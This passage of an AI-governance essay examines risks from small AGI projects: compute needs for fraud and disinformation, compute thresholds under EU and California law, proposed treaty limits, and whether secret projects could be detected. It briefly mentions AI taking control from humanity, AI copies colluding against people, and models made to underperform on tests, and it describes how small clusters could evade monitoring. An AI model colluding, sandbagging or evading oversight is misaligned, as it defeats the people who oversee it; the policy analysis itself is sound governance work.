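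Puri comes close to the opposite conclusion for more ordinary harms. The study looked at past disinformation campaigns, email frauds, voice-cloning scams and cases involving faked images. It broke each into the text, pictures and audio it required, then measured the compute a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters would need to produce them. Almost all the campaigns would run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, a type of data-centre chip from 2017, would provide more compute than the highest estimates, and they cost only thousands of dollars second-hand.

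These figures cover only the production of the material, not whether it would deceive anyone. Puri assumes that models of this size are good enough and acknowledges that nobody has fully shown this, though some evidence supports it. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group.

The study also found that a compute limit low enough to prevent such campaigns would block several ordinary uses of AI too. Puri measured uses including predicting the shapes of proteins and training recommendation systems, and every one needed more compute than any of the harmful campaigns. The compute for a single biomedical experiment could produce hundreds of millions of fake posts or images.

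Puri and Bengio et al. can both be right, because they discuss different harms. More compute helps at every stage of taking control away from humanity, while small models may already be good enough for fraud. Biological weapons may fall in between, since designing one might take a very capable model but few copies of it, and an attacker would still need a laboratory.

### When many people can build unsafe AGI

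In *AGI in a vulnerable world* (2020), Asya Bergal describes a future in which a very large number of people can build unsafe AGI before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal thinks this is particularly likely if safe AGI is much harder to build, if progress depends more on software than on compute, and if organisations are bad at keeping software secret. It is also more likely if individuals' computing power grows quickly and unsafe AGI is a fairly direct extension of existing methods, while safe AGI needs something new.

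The condition about secrecy already looks close to true, since several companies built their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. The condition about compute looks mostly false for language models, where the leaders' advantage comes largely from spending, but it would be true of the cheap design Byrnes expects. Nobody knows how much harder safe AGI is to build than unsafe AGI, and that difference probably matters most. If the two were equally hard, the first people to build AGI could make it safe and perhaps use it to protect everyone else.

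In a discussion of Bergal's essay, one commenter doubted that the world would ever reach the point where many people can build AGI. The commenter expected that a few people would be able to build it first, that one of them probably would, and that things would then get much better or much worse very quickly. The commenter allowed for two exceptions. Someone might discover a method that runs on hardware many people already own and fail to keep it secret, or a ban might hold back the first few developers while the technology kept getting cheaper.

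Another commenter thought that most people who could build unsafe AGI would choose not to. If each had a 1% chance of going ahead, about a hundred would probably have the ability before anyone used it. A third commenter had met two people who wanted to build AGI, one of whom claimed to be "prepared to walk over bodies" to do it. Two people are a tiny sample, but if many actors could build unsafe AGI, almost all of them would have to hold back to prevent it. Byrnes expects tens of thousands of capable actors. With even 10,000, the chance that anyone goes ahead stays below 10% only if each has less than about a one in 95,000 chance of doing so.

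The first AGI might not have much influence by itself. A commenter imagined one that costs $10 billion to deploy, in a world with a hundred slightly weaker systems at $100 million each and a million weaker ones at $10,000 each. Each group would cost $10 billion in total, so the strongest system would account for only a third of the resources in use. The commenter admitted that this argument fails if a system is cheap to run compared with what it cost to develop, because the owner of the best one could then run far more copies. Ergo's low running costs suggest that AI is now closer to this second case.

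Some readers also worried that AIs would side with one another. One expected copies of the same system to act as a single agent even if they had no information about each other, and thought different systems might cooperate too. Others replied that people often refuse to cooperate despite having similar brains, and that researchers already train copies of one system to compete against each other. If the worried readers are right, many weaker AIs would offer much less protection against a small project's system.

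### Can larger developers prepare the defences?

The largest investors will probably encounter most dangerous capabilities first, so Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare before these capabilities spread. Large developers would test their models for dangerous abilities and share the results, and could use their strongest models to build defences. For example, an advanced model could find flaws in widely used software before weaker models can exploit them.

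This is a good reason to think that a small project's system would often be less dangerous than the same system a few years earlier. But defenders may not have long to prepare. They might have several years if a project has $1 million and trains its own model, but four to ten months if it downloads an open model. By comparison, the first COVID-19 vaccine took about eleven months to reach authorisation after scientists published the virus's genome, even with governments spending billions of dollars on it.

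More time doesn't help much if a harm is far easier to cause than to stop, as may be true of biological weapons. Puri points out that defenders would have to vaccinate a whole population. In computer security, defenders might eventually have the advantage. Even so, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect a period when AI can carry out attacks but nobody has yet used it to secure all critical systems. Many companies lack the staff to install defences that already exist.

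Preparing for a danger also requires someone to see it coming. If an unknown team discovers a new method, no larger developer will have tested a similar system first. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone reduced the compute needed for language models by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. A method much better than the Transformer could eliminate many more years of warning.

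After such a discovery, the compute required might also fall unusually fast. One of Bergal's readers suggested that if the algorithm is new, something barely possible on an enormous cluster might need far less compute within a year, because nobody has yet found the obvious shortcuts. With a familiar algorithm, the same drop might take a couple of years. The world could therefore have little warning before a new method is discovered, and little time afterward before other teams could use it.

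The team's small size would still limit the damage at first. If its system needed a data centre to run, there would be few copies, and everyone else could use large numbers of weaker AIs against them. The worst case is a system that uses a new method and needs little computing power to run, because it could spread before anyone had worked out how to respond.

### Rules that use size as a test

Most current rules for advanced AI use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model or its developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, unless the developer can show otherwise. The European Commission can also classify models below that level as posing systemic risk. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026,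 applies above 10²⁶ FLOP. Its strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

At $3 per hour for each H100, a run at the EU threshold costs about $21 million and one at California's about $210 million, so nearly all small projects fall below both thresholds. A company such as Safe Superintelligence, which had billions of dollars but no revenue in mid-2026, could afford to train a model far above California's threshold, yet the revenue test would exempt it from having to publish a framework.

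Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with much lower limits. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for any above 10²² FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares 16 H100s to the cluster at a well-funded university lab. It adds a ban on further training of existing models above 10²³ FLOP.

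These limits would stop much more than frontier research. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the maximum allowed compute, and about 30 models already exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025, according to MIRI. Scher and colleagues set the limits this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system needs. Other treaty proposals are far more permissive. Two of those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) would ban only runs above 10²⁷ FLOP.

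| Training run | FLOP | California (10²⁶) | EU (10²⁵) | Scher and colleagues' treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on R1's answers | 3 × 10²⁰ | Below | Below | Allowed |
| Ten H100s for two weeks (Byrnes) | 5 × 10²¹ | Below | Below | Allowed |
| INTELLECT-1 | 6 × 10²² | Below | Below | Needs approval |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | Below | Below | Needs approval |
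| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Below | Below | Banned |
| One run using SingularityNET's $53 million hardware budget | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | Below | Above | Banned |

The two smallest runs in the table fall below every size threshold. Adapting an existing model takes so little new compute that even a strict limit on further training would not cover it. If Byrnes's estimate is right, a team could build a new kind of AGI with fewer than 16 chips and stay below the level where monitoring starts.

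Scher and colleagues recognise this weakness and would restrict some research whatever its size. The restrictions would cover training spread over distant machines, which groups such as Prime Intellect use, and methods that greatly reduce the compute needed for superintelligence. They could later cover different approaches to AI, such as a brain-like design. A small project could then break the rules because of what it studied, even if it never ran a large experiment.

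Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time. If the compute needed for some capability falls threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a system that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take 10²⁴ after about two years and 10²² after a little over six. If it falls tenfold a year, the system will reach those levels after one year and three years. Regulators can lower a threshold, but it will then cover more and more ordinary research.

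Puri would prefer to test what models can do. Such tests are a better guide to danger than compute, but nobody can test a model without knowing it exists, and a dishonest developer could make it perform badly when tested. With a rule based on size, regulators at least know where to look first. If Bengio and colleagues are right about the worst harms, the largest developers are the right place to start.

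### Could anyone detect a secret project?

Before today's language models, writers already disagreed about how easily an AGI project could be detected. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite several who thought people could develop AGI in secret much more easily than nuclear weapons, because it needs less infrastructure. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that advanced research tends to require large investments, which even fairly modest surveillance might reveal. Today, which side is right depends mostly on the size of the project.

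Koopmanschap and Barten find that outsiders can usually detect a facility with 10,000 H100s, mainly by satellite. Such a facility uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs large cooling equipment that would look strange on most buildings of its size. A facility with 1,000 can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or hotel. One with 100 fits in a shipping container and has nothing distinctive on the outside. In one test, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it.

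These results cover only four sites, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than the public research describes. But nobody was trying to hide these facilities, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

A hundred H100s could carry out 10²² FLOP in about three days and 10²⁴ in under ten months. A project could therefore break Scher and colleagues' treaty limits with a facility that looks like any other container, so detection works badly at that scale. Detection works fairly well at the scale of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, because reaching it in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would be much harder to hide.

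Tracking chips from the factory may be more effective than searching for buildings. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips and their components, and inspectors could follow each chip to its destination, even to a small cluster. But about 20 million AI chips are already in circulation worldwide. Researchers have traced nearly 16 million of them to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. That would be enough for 10,000 hidden clusters of 100 chips each. Their analysis also leaves out consumer graphics cards, which a small project could buy in a shop.

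Research is harder to detect than training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers could have found about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, though, so researchers eventually have to test them at a scale that is easier to detect. A new approach that works on a few chips wouldn't need these larger tests.

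People are the other source of information. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates spies, leaks, interviews and whistleblowers as highly feasible methods that would take less than a year to set up. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. He estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Some rule-breakers might publish their results because they believe in their work.

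But a small team has fewer people who might reveal the project. If each member has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, somebody will almost certainly report a 100-person project that year, but the chance is only 14% for a three-person project. AI agents could make teams even smaller by doing work that used to require staff. Scher warns that once AI can do most of the research, a secret project will need only compute.

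Most small AGI projects aren't secret, and many advertise for users and volunteers, but it's hard to know which of them to worry about. If a brain-like method looks useless until shortly before it succeeds, as Byrnes predicts, an inspector could visit the right team a year before its breakthrough and find nothing to report.
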